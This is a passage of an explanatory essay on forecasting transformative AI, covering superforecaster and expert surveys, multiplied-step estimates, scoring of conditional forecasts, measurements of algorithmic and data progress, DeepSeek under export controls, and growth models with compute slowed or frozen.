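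The superforecasters didn't believe the model's result. With their inputs, it gives a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but in a survey at the end of the tournament their own median was 3.75 per cent. The survey used a demanding definition, a year in which the world economy is more than 15 per cent larger than in any earlier year. For AI that could fully substitute for human labour or have a comparably large effect, they gave 13 per cent. They had also never forecast how much compute transformative AI needs, which strongly affects the model's result. The 35 per cent figure therefore combines their inputs with Cotra's compute requirement, and nobody holds it as their own forecast.

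Forecasts for several of the model's inputs soon proved wrong. Hadshar reports that by 2023, Epoch AI's estimates of the largest training run had already shown the $35 million forecast for 2024 to be too low. Cotra and the superforecasters had also both missed on compute per dollar, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters were closer than Cotra on algorithmic progress, but their 1.6 years still looks slow beside an Epoch AI estimate of 0.75 years from past data. The 2090 date is therefore useful mainly for showing how much the model depends on spending.

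### Multiplying the steps

Forecasters can also break AGI into events that must all happen and multiply their probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, used ten events, each with a probability conditional on the earlier ones having happened. Their target was AI that does nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour.

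| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
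| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Multiplying the probabilities of ten steps gives a low result even when no single step looks very unlikely. To reach 10 per cent, the steps would have to average about 79 per cent each. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that this method is almost bound to give low odds, and they consider whether they missed other routes to AGI or gave probabilities that ignore the success of earlier steps. They deny both, saying that their steps are generic and that several of their figures would be quite different if they did not assume the earlier steps had succeeded. For instance, they expect much faster construction of chip factories and a higher risk of war in a world on course for AGI.

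A critic objected that the meaning of the 60 per cent for algorithms was unclear. Compute and algorithms mostly trade off, and the critic guessed that machine learning from 2013 could do more or less anything current systems do, given much more compute and some fiddling. The probability of inventing "the algorithms" therefore depends on how much compute they may use. If they may use any amount, slow progress so far is weak evidence that they are hard to invent, because nobody has had that much compute to try. If they have to be affordable, the step overlaps with the one on running costs, and multiplying the two probabilities counts the same difficulty twice.

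The two authors replied that the world clearly didn't have the algorithms and data for AGI yet, and that their cost step already covered a wide range of compute needs. In that step, they do give an 80 per cent chance that AGI needs between one ten-thousandth and 10,000 times the brain's processing, and they combine this range with a hardware forecast. Algorithms that need little compute can therefore compensate for slow chips within that step. But the authors don't specify in their reply how much compute they assumed for the 60 per cent figure.

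Suppose, for example, that AGI needs 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and chips and algorithms will each supply four, six or eight, with equal chances. Someone who requires at least six from each multiplies two thirds by two thirds and gets a 44 per cent chance of reaching 12. But eight from algorithms and four from chips would also be enough, as would the reverse. Counting every combination that adds up to 12 or more gives 67 per cent.

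The critic made a similar complaint about the last five steps, arguing that a war would make AGI harder to build but not impossible, so it should delay the date instead of counting as a failure. The authors answered that they had estimated the chance of a delay beyond 2043, not the chance of a war. For depressions, they took a 10 per cent chance of a severe one in twenty years and a 50 per cent chance that it would push AGI past the deadline, which gives the 5 per cent risk in the table. This definition makes the step meaningful, but it also makes its probability depend on the earlier steps. If AGI is hard and would only just arrive by 2043, a two-year disruption would make it miss the deadline, but if it would otherwise arrive in 2033, hardly any disruption would delay it that long.

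Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to substitute their own numbers and expect them to struggle to get above 10 per cent. A reader who changes one step at a time is assuming "all else equal". If she raises only the chance that costs fall enough, from 16 to 60 per cent, the product rises to 1.5 per cent. But if AI is that cheap to run, the world needs fewer chips, and it probably reaches the target earlier, with more time to recover from disruptions. If she therefore also raises the chance of sufficient chip production to 80 per cent and the combined chance of avoiding derailment from 38 to 60 per cent, the product is 4.1 per cent, and nearly two thirds of that comes from the changes she would have missed by adjusting only the cost estimate.

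### Imagined milestones

Forecasters can also compare how much the same imagined event would change their minds. *AI Timelines*, published by Habryka, is a written conversation from 2023 in which Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried this. Their median forecasts for when AI could replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs were 4 years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

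Kokotajlo sketched a future in six stages, and each of them gave a probability of AGI by 2027 after every stage.

| Latest stage to have happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a bigger model can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Q3 2024: it becomes a popular general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a still bigger model plays some games decently at first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
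| Q3 2025: millions treat it as a coworker, and AI researchers reportedly become twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: it does basically all the AI research at its developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Q3 2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The answers are easier to compare as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. At the coworker stage, Kokotajlo's odds rise about fourfold, Cotra's threefold and Erdil's about two and a half times, so they roughly agree on how strong the evidence from this stage would be. Most of the difference between their probabilities at that point comes from their initial probabilities and how they updated at earlier stages.

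Erdil's odds rise 44-fold at the next stage, while the others' rise only about twofold. Most of his increase depends on how he read a few words in the hastily written scenario. He took them to mean that AI was running almost the whole laboratory, which he thought would already require AGI. If AI only did the research, he said, his probability might barely move.

In the conversation, Erdil also gave a 50 per cent chance that models based on compute capture most of what matters. If he assumed they do, he would more or less agree with Cotra. His doubt about the whole approach therefore explains much of the 27-year gap between Cotra's median and his later one, and new estimates of chip supply would do little to close it.

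Kokotajlo guessed that if one kept "hardware & compute progress constant" in a growth model, automated engineers would still speed up research rapidly, though somewhat less. The phrase could mean that compute stops growing or that it keeps growing at its usual rate. The second reading fits better, since he had just said that the engineers wouldn't help OpenAI get chips much faster. He added that he would expect a stall if he thought today's models were far too small, because the engineers would use up the easy improvements and then have to wait for bigger computers.

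Later comments on the conversation give a rough check on its forecasts. One reader thought Kokotajlo's scenario had been somewhat too aggressive for 2024 and Erdil's expectations much too slow. Erdil had imagined AI companies with $30 billion a year in revenue after ten years, but by the time of the comments three years looked more likely. Cotra wrote that her timeline had become substantially shorter, mainly because AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks lasting a few hours. In August 2026, however, Kokotajlo still expected the automated coder to come in the future, though his scenario had AI doing basically all the research at one company months earlier.

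METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, used more precise milestones in a pilot study published in August 2025. It asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. The study defined tripling as a two-year period in which effective compute grows by as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. The median probability was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

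Both groups then assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Their medians became 20.5 and 18 per cent, which narrowed the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can do such projects would settle most of their disagreement. Better scores on day-long research tasks would settle much less, because many participants already expected AI to achieve those scores by 2027.

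The superforecasters' change is easy to explain. If they gave tripling a 5 per cent chance without this research ability and an 18 per cent chance with it, their overall forecast of 8 per cent implies that they gave the ability about a 23 per cent chance. The same calculation for the experts implies 97 per cent, which is hard to believe. The experts may have thought that the ability makes little difference, or their median may not reflect changes in individual forecasts. In a group of eight, one or two answers can move the median.

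Neither group thought growth in physical compute was likely to speed up much. Both groups thought improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely to accelerate. So the participants were mostly forecasting whether AI could make algorithms improve faster while compute grew at roughly its usual pace.

Experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the consequences of tripled progress, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, even when both assumed that progress had tripled. Before making this assumption, the median expert gave every such outcome a probability above 18 per cent, and the median superforecaster gave each one less than 0.5 per cent. Both groups raised their estimates under the assumption without closing the gap. But they interpreted the assumption differently, as experts generally took tripled progress to mean AGI while superforecasters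 were divided on whether it did.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for economics in a larger study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast the American economy, both unconditionally and under slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. Respondents also gave each scenario a probability. This separates disagreement about AI, where people give the scenarios different probabilities, from disagreement about economics, where they forecast different growth under the same scenario, such as rapid progress.

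The experts disagreed mostly about economics. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5 per cent when no scenario was specified, and the experts expected about 4 per cent under rapid progress. Forecasters who want to know why their dates differ could use the same design with compute scenarios, asking for the probability of each scenario and a date under it.

### Scoring a supposition

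Forecasting platforms score a prediction by comparing it with what happened. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event an 80 per cent chance gets 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it didn't.

A conditional forecast is scored only if its condition is met, so a careless one may go unpenalised. A forecaster might give AGI a 30 per cent chance by 2035 if a treaty freezes the number of chips in 2028. If no treaty appears, she would have fared no worse by saying 3 per cent or 90. A question about how AI would have developed with compute stuck at its 2012 level can never be scored against an outcome, because its condition is already false. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses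 of AGI forecasting, and adding conditions makes the shortage worse.

Platforms often ask conditional questions in pairs, such as the chance of AGI by 2035 if governments cap compute and the chance if they don't. The difference between the two forecasts can be a poor estimate of the cap's effect, as the invented figures below show.

| Kind of future | Share of futures | Chance of a cap | AGI by 2035 with a cap | AGI by 2035 without one |
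|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progresses fast | 50% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| AI progresses slowly | 50% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The cap lowers the chance of AGI by 10 points whether progress is fast or slow. But governments are more likely to impose it when progress is fast, so progress is fast in 80 per cent of futures with a cap and 40 per cent of those without. Accurate forecasters would therefore put the chance of AGI at 42 per cent with a cap and 36 per cent without, and the cap would appear to raise it by 6 points. Both forecasts are correct for someone who observes whether a cap was imposed, but the difference between them would mislead someone deciding whether to impose one, because it doesn't measure the cap's effect.

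The same problem affects conditional prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome and get their money back if the condition fails. Defenders argue that it disappears if traders know everything the government knows just before it decides, because prices then already reflect how fast AI is progressing and the decision reveals nothing new. Critics answer that officials may have seen secret test results, and that a market has to be useful long before the decision. Deciding by lottery whether the cap takes effect would remove the problem, as in any randomised experiment, but governments are unlikely to choose a treaty that way.

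Forecasters can be scored on questions with no outcome to check by how well they predict one another's answers. A platform can ask two separate groups the same counterfactual question and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. This gives people a reason to think carefully about the counterfactual, but it also rewards shared mistakes. The tournament's superforecasters would have scored well by predicting each other's forecast of $35 million for the largest training run, which was wrong within months.

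The outcome being forecast can also be agreement itself, as in the 2026 panel's question about AGI. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument over whether it counts, should answer 2045. Panellists also forecast what share of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030. Someone who answers 20 per cent for rapid progress may be certain that a fifth of the panel will choose it, or may see a 20 per cent chance that everyone will. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out that such answers aren't probabilities of the scenarios.

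Short-term questions with measurable outcomes help us judge how far to trust a panel's longer forecasts. In the spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before it closed, a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left. This suggests the panel's dates may be too late, though success at software tasks falls far short of outperforming top professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

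## What measurements and real shortages show about how inputs depend on each other

Panels and surveys collect opinions about what drives AI progress. Researchers have also tried to measure it, by training old and new designs side by side or by working backwards from the records of published models. The United States has run something like an experiment by limiting which chips companies in China can buy. The measurements are good evidence that some methods are worth more when compute is plentiful. They are much weaker evidence about how fast researchers would find new methods if compute stopped growing, which a forecaster needs to know to answer the freeze question.

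### How much less compute a newer method needs

The AlexNet study measured algorithmic progress by rebuilding well-known models. Doing this for every old language model would be expensive, so most estimates of how much compute newer methods save rely on statistics about existing models.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known scaling law:

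L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues let the effective values of N and D grow exponentially with the year of publication, so that a 2022 model performs like a bigger 2016 model trained on more text. They take the growth rates that best fit past results as their estimate of algorithmic progress.

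Training compute is proportional to parameters times data (N × D), so their rates of improvement add. If better methods halved the parameters needed for a given performance every 24 months and the data needed every 12 months (invented figures), the compute needed would halve every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. The study also found a halving time of roughly 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 14 months, which means the compute needed fell almost threefold each year.

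Later estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. In three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at different amounts of compute, the score rose on average by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or about 0.39 for a tenfold increase. The scores of the best models of each period also rose by about 0.297 a year beyond what extra compute explained. Getting that gain from compute alone would take exp(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute each year. The result depends heavily on which family is used. Llama 2 alone gives four times a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives twenty, and the whole range runs from no progress to fifty times.

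In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led both studies, reviewed the available estimates and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. His guess includes improvements to the training that follows a model's main run. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If a task needs 1,000 times more compute than developers have, better methods alone would close the gap in three years at a constant tenfold a year, in about six and a half at the 2024 rate, and in ten at twofold.

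One reason for the uncertainty is that developers with the most chips often have the best methods too. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods in any given year, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make progress look up to nine times faster than it was. Comparing single pairs of models is even less reliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that reduction every month for a year would cut the compute needed by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. That is implausibly large, so most of the reduction must reflect a difference between the two companies rather than a month of progress.

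All these estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly. Ho and colleagues write in the 2025 study that algorithmic progress could still add about 0.3 to the score each year if training compute stayed fixed, compared with 0.55 for the best models when everything grows. The 0.3 estimate holds only if methods would have improved just as fast without the extra compute, which means setting dA/dC to zero in the total-effect formula. They also assume that a method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, because they had too little data to test this.

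### Savings that grow with scale

Two groups have tested that assumption. As research manager Henry Josephson describes on Epoch AI's site, a team at the University of Chicago's XLab sorted methods into those that help at any model size and those that help only in large models. The team trained a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about a ninth of the full size, with and without several methods. Three helped even at this size: layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range; rotary embeddings, which give the model each token's position; and FlashAttention, which reorganises calculations so that the chip moves less data. Together they cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 3.5.

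The transformer itself gives a saving of 10- to 50-fold at large scale, according to earlier research that the team reviewed. Josephson estimates that methods of this kind account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total saving so far. But the team trained only one size of model, so its own experiments could not test whether savings grow with scale. It sorted the methods partly by whether they appeared in small published models or only in large ones. It also held data fixed and left out everything developers do to a model after the main training run.

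Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the effect of scale directly. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs, the design that most language models used before the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They also removed several improvements made since 2017 from the transformer, which raised the compute it needed by about the same factor at every size.

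Algebra shows why the gap between the designs widens. Suppose the loss, minus the part that no model can remove, falls in proportion to C^−a for an LSTM and C^−b for a transformer, where C is compute and b is larger than a. The factor by which a transformer reduces the compute needed to match an LSTM then grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b), where C is the LSTM's compute. If a is three quarters of b, every 10,000-fold increase in the LSTM's compute makes this factor ten times larger. An economist would measure that as a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even if nobody had invented anything in the meantime.

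Something similar happened when developers changed how they divided compute between parameters and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended that developers spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small runs but more in larger ones.

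Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to the compute that developers used in 2023:

| Change | Saving at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Dividing compute better between parameters and data | 3.7-fold |
| Methods that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All of these together | about 3,360-fold |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the total in orders of magnitude. For someone training with only 10^16 FLOP, the total saving might be about 20-fold. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies a saving of about 22,000-fold over the same period, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. That factor might come from better data or methods the group didn't test.

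The 2023 figures are extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs, which used less than 10^17 FLOP, so a small error in either slope would change the result a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

These experiments are evidence that compute and algorithms interact, as in the earlier example where both together raised a score sixfold. They don't show how much compute helps researchers find new methods. If compute were frozen at today's level, developers would keep the savings that transformers give at today's scale but miss the further savings from larger runs. Measured algorithmic progress could then slow sharply even if researchers kept inventing at the same pace.

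The size of the slowdown depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the model. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so growth on that comparison is zero. A forecaster who extends the 63 per cent trend is therefore counting on savings that a developer who already uses transformers will not get.

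Scale can't explain all capability gains, though. As Epoch AI points out in its essay, capabilities also improved in the year before February 2026, even though training compute grew little. Better data seems a more likely explanation for that year's gains.

### A method that depends on memory limits

The value of multi-query attention, a method from 2019, depends on memory. When a language model generates text, it processes earlier tokens through many parallel "heads", and it normally stores separate numbers about each token for each head. These numbers take up most of the working memory that each conversation needs. With multi-query attention, all the heads share one set of numbers per token, so a model with 32 heads stores 1/32 as many.

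In the earlier example, the chip had room for forty conversations and produced 2,000 tokens a second. If each record is 32 times smaller, 1,280 conversations fit. Reading the memory still takes 20 milliseconds, but the arithmetic for 1,280 tokens takes about 51 milliseconds, so arithmetic limits the chip's speed. The chip then produces about 25,000 tokens a second, more than twelve times the original rate.

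A chip with unlimited memory and bandwidth would produce about 25,000 tokens a second with or without multi-query attention, because arithmetic would be the limit. Multi-query attention therefore helps in this example only because of the memory limit. It would also let a chip with limited memory benefit from faster arithmetic, which would have made almost no difference before.

The XLab team found that multi-query attention did not reduce training compute. In 2019 researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory hardly mattered, and its benefits became clear only later, in large models such as Google's PaLM. The usual figures for algorithmic progress are based on training compute, so they leave out methods like this. A forecaster who imagines plentiful FLOP and scarce memory should give such methods a lot of weight.

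### Better data counted as better algorithms

Most estimates treat any improvement that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues that this name is misleading because most of the improvement comes from better data. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Differences in design can hardly explain a factor of a million, but the training data also changed a great deal, as developers moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully processed text, much of it written by other models.

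In the most direct test, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on every combination of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was that of OLMo-2, an open model. They compared the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

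Changing both the data and the recipe saved less than the product of the two separate savings. That product is 44-fold, but the combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined changes to a model's design. Multiplying the separate savings predicted 21.7-fold, but the actual saving was 7.9-fold. In both cases the product was almost three times too large, so forecasters who multiply separately measured gains will probably overestimate the combined gain.

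Patel and Han nevertheless conclude that data and recipes work mostly independently, because adding one effect for the data and one for the recipe explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. This is hard to reconcile with the missing factor of three. Noise may explain the discrepancy, since they trained most combinations only once and some results were odd. For example, training on the Pile, a large collection, gave much lower scores than training on the Reddit-based collection from 2019, perhaps because the Pile's legal opinions and computer code were little help with the test questions.

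The result may not hold for the largest models either. Small models can store little, so their developers have to choose training text carefully, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also point out that many design improvements since 2019 were meant to stop large training runs from breaking down. These improvements save little compute in a small run, but a large run might not work without them. In that case, design improvements and compute are complements, and researchers would underestimate the improvements if they tested them only in small runs.

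Better data is also hard to separate from compute. One way to get it is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. That 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the larger model, and developers can't use distillation unless someone has enough compute to train the larger model first.

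If better data accounts for most of the measured "algorithmic progress", holding only the algorithms fixed would remove much less of it than the name suggests. Beren does see signs that design changes have recently begun to matter more, including new ways to store the working record and to adjust a model's parameters during training.

### Old chess programs on new machines

Computer chess makes it easier to separate the effects of hardware and software, because old programs still run on new machines. By one rough comparison, a team could have matched Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion, while spending 50 times less on computing if it had software from about twenty years later, or more than 1,000 times less if it kept the old software and instead had hardware from twenty years later. This suggests that hardware contributed much more than software.

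The answer reverses if the target is the standard of play in 2015. The old program improves more and more slowly as it gets more compute, so practically no amount of hardware would bring it to that level. Modern software is essential for this target, and hardware seems to matter less. Both answers come from the same programs and machines. They differ because the first is about how few resources a team would need to reach an old standard, and the second is about what it would take to reach a new one.

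Modern programs also beat old ones on the same hardware, unless the machine is too old to have enough memory to load the modern program. The advantage of better software therefore depends on having enough memory, even in a game with fixed rules.

In other fields, hardware and software can contribute about equally to progress. Ho and colleagues describe a study of programs that solve logic puzzles known as SAT problems. It found that 2019 programs running on 1999 computers solved about as many problems as early-2000s programs running on 2019 computers.

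For AI timelines, the second chess question is usually the relevant one, because no existing system has reached human level. Studies of how much compute developers now need to match AlexNet or GPT-2 address the first question. They may understate the role of new methods if today's methods stop improving with more compute before they reach human level. They may also overstate what new methods can do without more compute, since many new methods work well only in large runs.

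### DeepSeek and the export controls

American export controls come closer to freezing an input in practice than any experiment so far. The first rules, from October 2022, covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then made the H800 for Chinese customers, with as much memory as its H100 but connections between chips that were less than half as fast. A year after the first rules, the United States restricted the H800 too, and in December 2024 it restricted exports of the fast memory used in AI chips.

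DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and some of its methods reflect these limits more than others. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the arithmetic about 18-fold. But the chips still have to hold all 671 billion in memory, and the parameters a token needs may be on another machine, which makes slow connections a serious problem. DeepSeek's engineers therefore limited each token to four machines and arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data was moving. They also did much of the arithmetic with one-byte numbers, which take half the memory of the usual two-byte ones.

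In its papers, DeepSeek presents the limit of four machines as a way around slow connections. Another of its methods, multi-head latent attention, stores a compressed version of each conversation's working record. DeepSeek justifies this method mainly as a way to serve users more cheaply. Any developer would want that, so DeepSeek might well have invented the method without export controls.

The results were close to those of the leading American companies. Ho (2026), in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, cites an estimate that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compare downloadable models, many of them Chinese, with the best closed models. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best downloadable models had been four months behind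 on average since January 2026, up from about three months in October 2025. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

In the same data, training compute and capability are only loosely linked across companies. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 146 with about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-5, from four months earlier, scored 150 with roughly 16 times as much compute, and Grok 4 scored 147 with roughly 120 times as much. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but even if they are several times too high, DeepSeek used much less.

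DeepSeek's compute was never frozen, so its case doesn't show that a worldwide freeze would delay progress by only four months. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the first export controls, and DeepSeek could buy H800s legally for about a year. Chinese companies have also obtained smuggled chips and rented chips through cloud services, according to Ho. Nobody outside these companies knows exactly how much compute they had, so both the size of the shortage and its effect are uncertain.

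DeepSeek could also learn from companies that had plenty of chips. Once OpenAI had released o1, others knew that a reasoning model was possible and roughly how to build one. Chinese developers can also train their models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Ho writes that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, when about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into another model. Ho guesses that distillation lets a company get close to the best models with several times less compute, but that this saving can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

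Companies that follow the leaders can save on data too. The newsletter Interconnects reports that leading American companies pay enormous sums for new training data and practice tasks, which developers a little behind them, often Chinese, later buy at a steep discount. In a worldwide freeze, followers would have no company with more chips to copy from and nobody to pay the high early prices. The four-month lag therefore probably understates the delay a worldwide shortage would cause.

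But chips may not explain all of the lag. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs, so the American companies may attract stronger staff. DeepSeek is also famous because it did unusually well, so its results are a poor guide to how the shortage affected other companies.

### Whether compute speeds up discovery

DeepSeek's methods are some evidence that a shortage of compute redirects research towards efficiency, but hardly any evidence that it speeds research up overall. The case is often taken to show that scarcity leads to better methods. Ho agrees that a company short of compute has more reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, whereas a company with a huge training run has more to lose if an untested idea fails. But he points out that Google and OpenAI had plenty of chips when they developed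 the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models.

The case for the opposite effect, that more compute leads to more discoveries, is stronger but indirect. Developers spend most of their compute on experiments, even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025. If they could get the same ideas from small tests or from other companies' papers, they would have little reason to spend so much. Epoch AI also quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many new methods "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A good method can also look useless until someone tries it in a large model. Training with human feedback and training for reasoning would probably not have been worthwhile with GPT-2.

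Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, doubts that discovery needs experiments that large. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though only a few companies can now afford the largest training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of H100s, far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago. They may both be right. If so, freezing compute at today's level would harm discovery less than freezing it at the 2015 level, because developers would still have enough chips for medium-sized experiments. But they couldn't learn which methods work only in runs larger than today's.

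The evidence for these links is uneven. The interaction between training compute and the transformer has the best support, because Gundlach and colleagues measured it directly and an earlier study of speech models found the same pattern, though nobody has measured it at today's scale. The effect of memory on the value of multi-query attention follows from arithmetic. Better data clearly accounts for part of what people call algorithmic progress, and probably most of it at small scale, but its share in the largest models is unknown. No experiment has yet shown how much faster a research team finds new methods when it has more compute. A forecaster can therefore justify assuming that algorithmic progress would slow in a freeze, but any figure for the slowdown, including zero, is a guess.

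## Growth models run with compute frozen or slowed

A forecaster can turn that guess into a date by putting it into a growth model, a set of equations for how fast AI improves. The equations state what responds to compute and by how much, instead of assuming "all else equal", so other people can see each guess and try a different one. In three recent models, the growth of compute slows or stops. AI progress slows in two of them and can speed up in the third, largely because the modellers disagree about whether AI workers can make up for missing chips.

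### Halving the growth of compute

Whitfill and colleagues use two equations. The first links the time horizon to compute and algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

Here Y is the length of task that AI completes half the time, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F stands for whatever rule turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve:

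dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experiment compute, ∝ means "is proportional to", and β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiment compute makes algorithms improve faster, but each further improvement is harder because researchers find the easier ideas first.

If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, this fraction settles at a constant. When the top grows faster than the bottom, algorithms improve faster until the bottom grows just as fast, and the reverse happens when the bottom grows faster. Once the two grow at the same rate, algorithms grow λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. If training and experiment compute both grow at a rate g, effective compute therefore grows at (1 + λ/β)g.

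The last step relies on the years from 2019 to 2025, when compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates. This fits a rule in which each extra 1 per cent of effective compute lengthens the horizon by a constant percentage, h. The horizon's growth rate is then

h × (1 + λ/β) × g

Since h, λ and β don't change, halving g halves the growth of the horizon.

The paper puts h at about 0.454 and takes a value of 0.95 for λ/β from a separate estimate for OpenAI. This ratio corresponds to dA/dC in the earlier formula for the total effect of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, or 0.60 orders of magnitude, algorithms add another 0.57. Multiplying the total of 1.17 by 0.454 gives 0.53 orders of magnitude a year, so the horizon doubles about every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025. If compute grows only twofold a year, algorithmic progress slows too, and the horizon takes about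 14 months to double. A forecaster who assumed that algorithms would keep improving at their old pace would predict nine months.

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether h is constant. Within each family, developers trained models of different sizes with nearly the same methods, so A stays fixed while C varies. If h is constant, horizon plotted against compute on log scales should form a straight line with the same slope for both families. One shared slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within the groups of results, across about four orders of magnitude of compute. Correcting for Llama's training data, which was the same size for every model, raised that to 95 per cent.

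This supports the first equation fairly well, though most of the horizons came from converting other test scores, and the line flattens somewhat at the top. It doesn't test the second equation, because algorithms don't change within a family. The link from experiment compute to new methods, which matters most if compute is frozen, is still an assumption.

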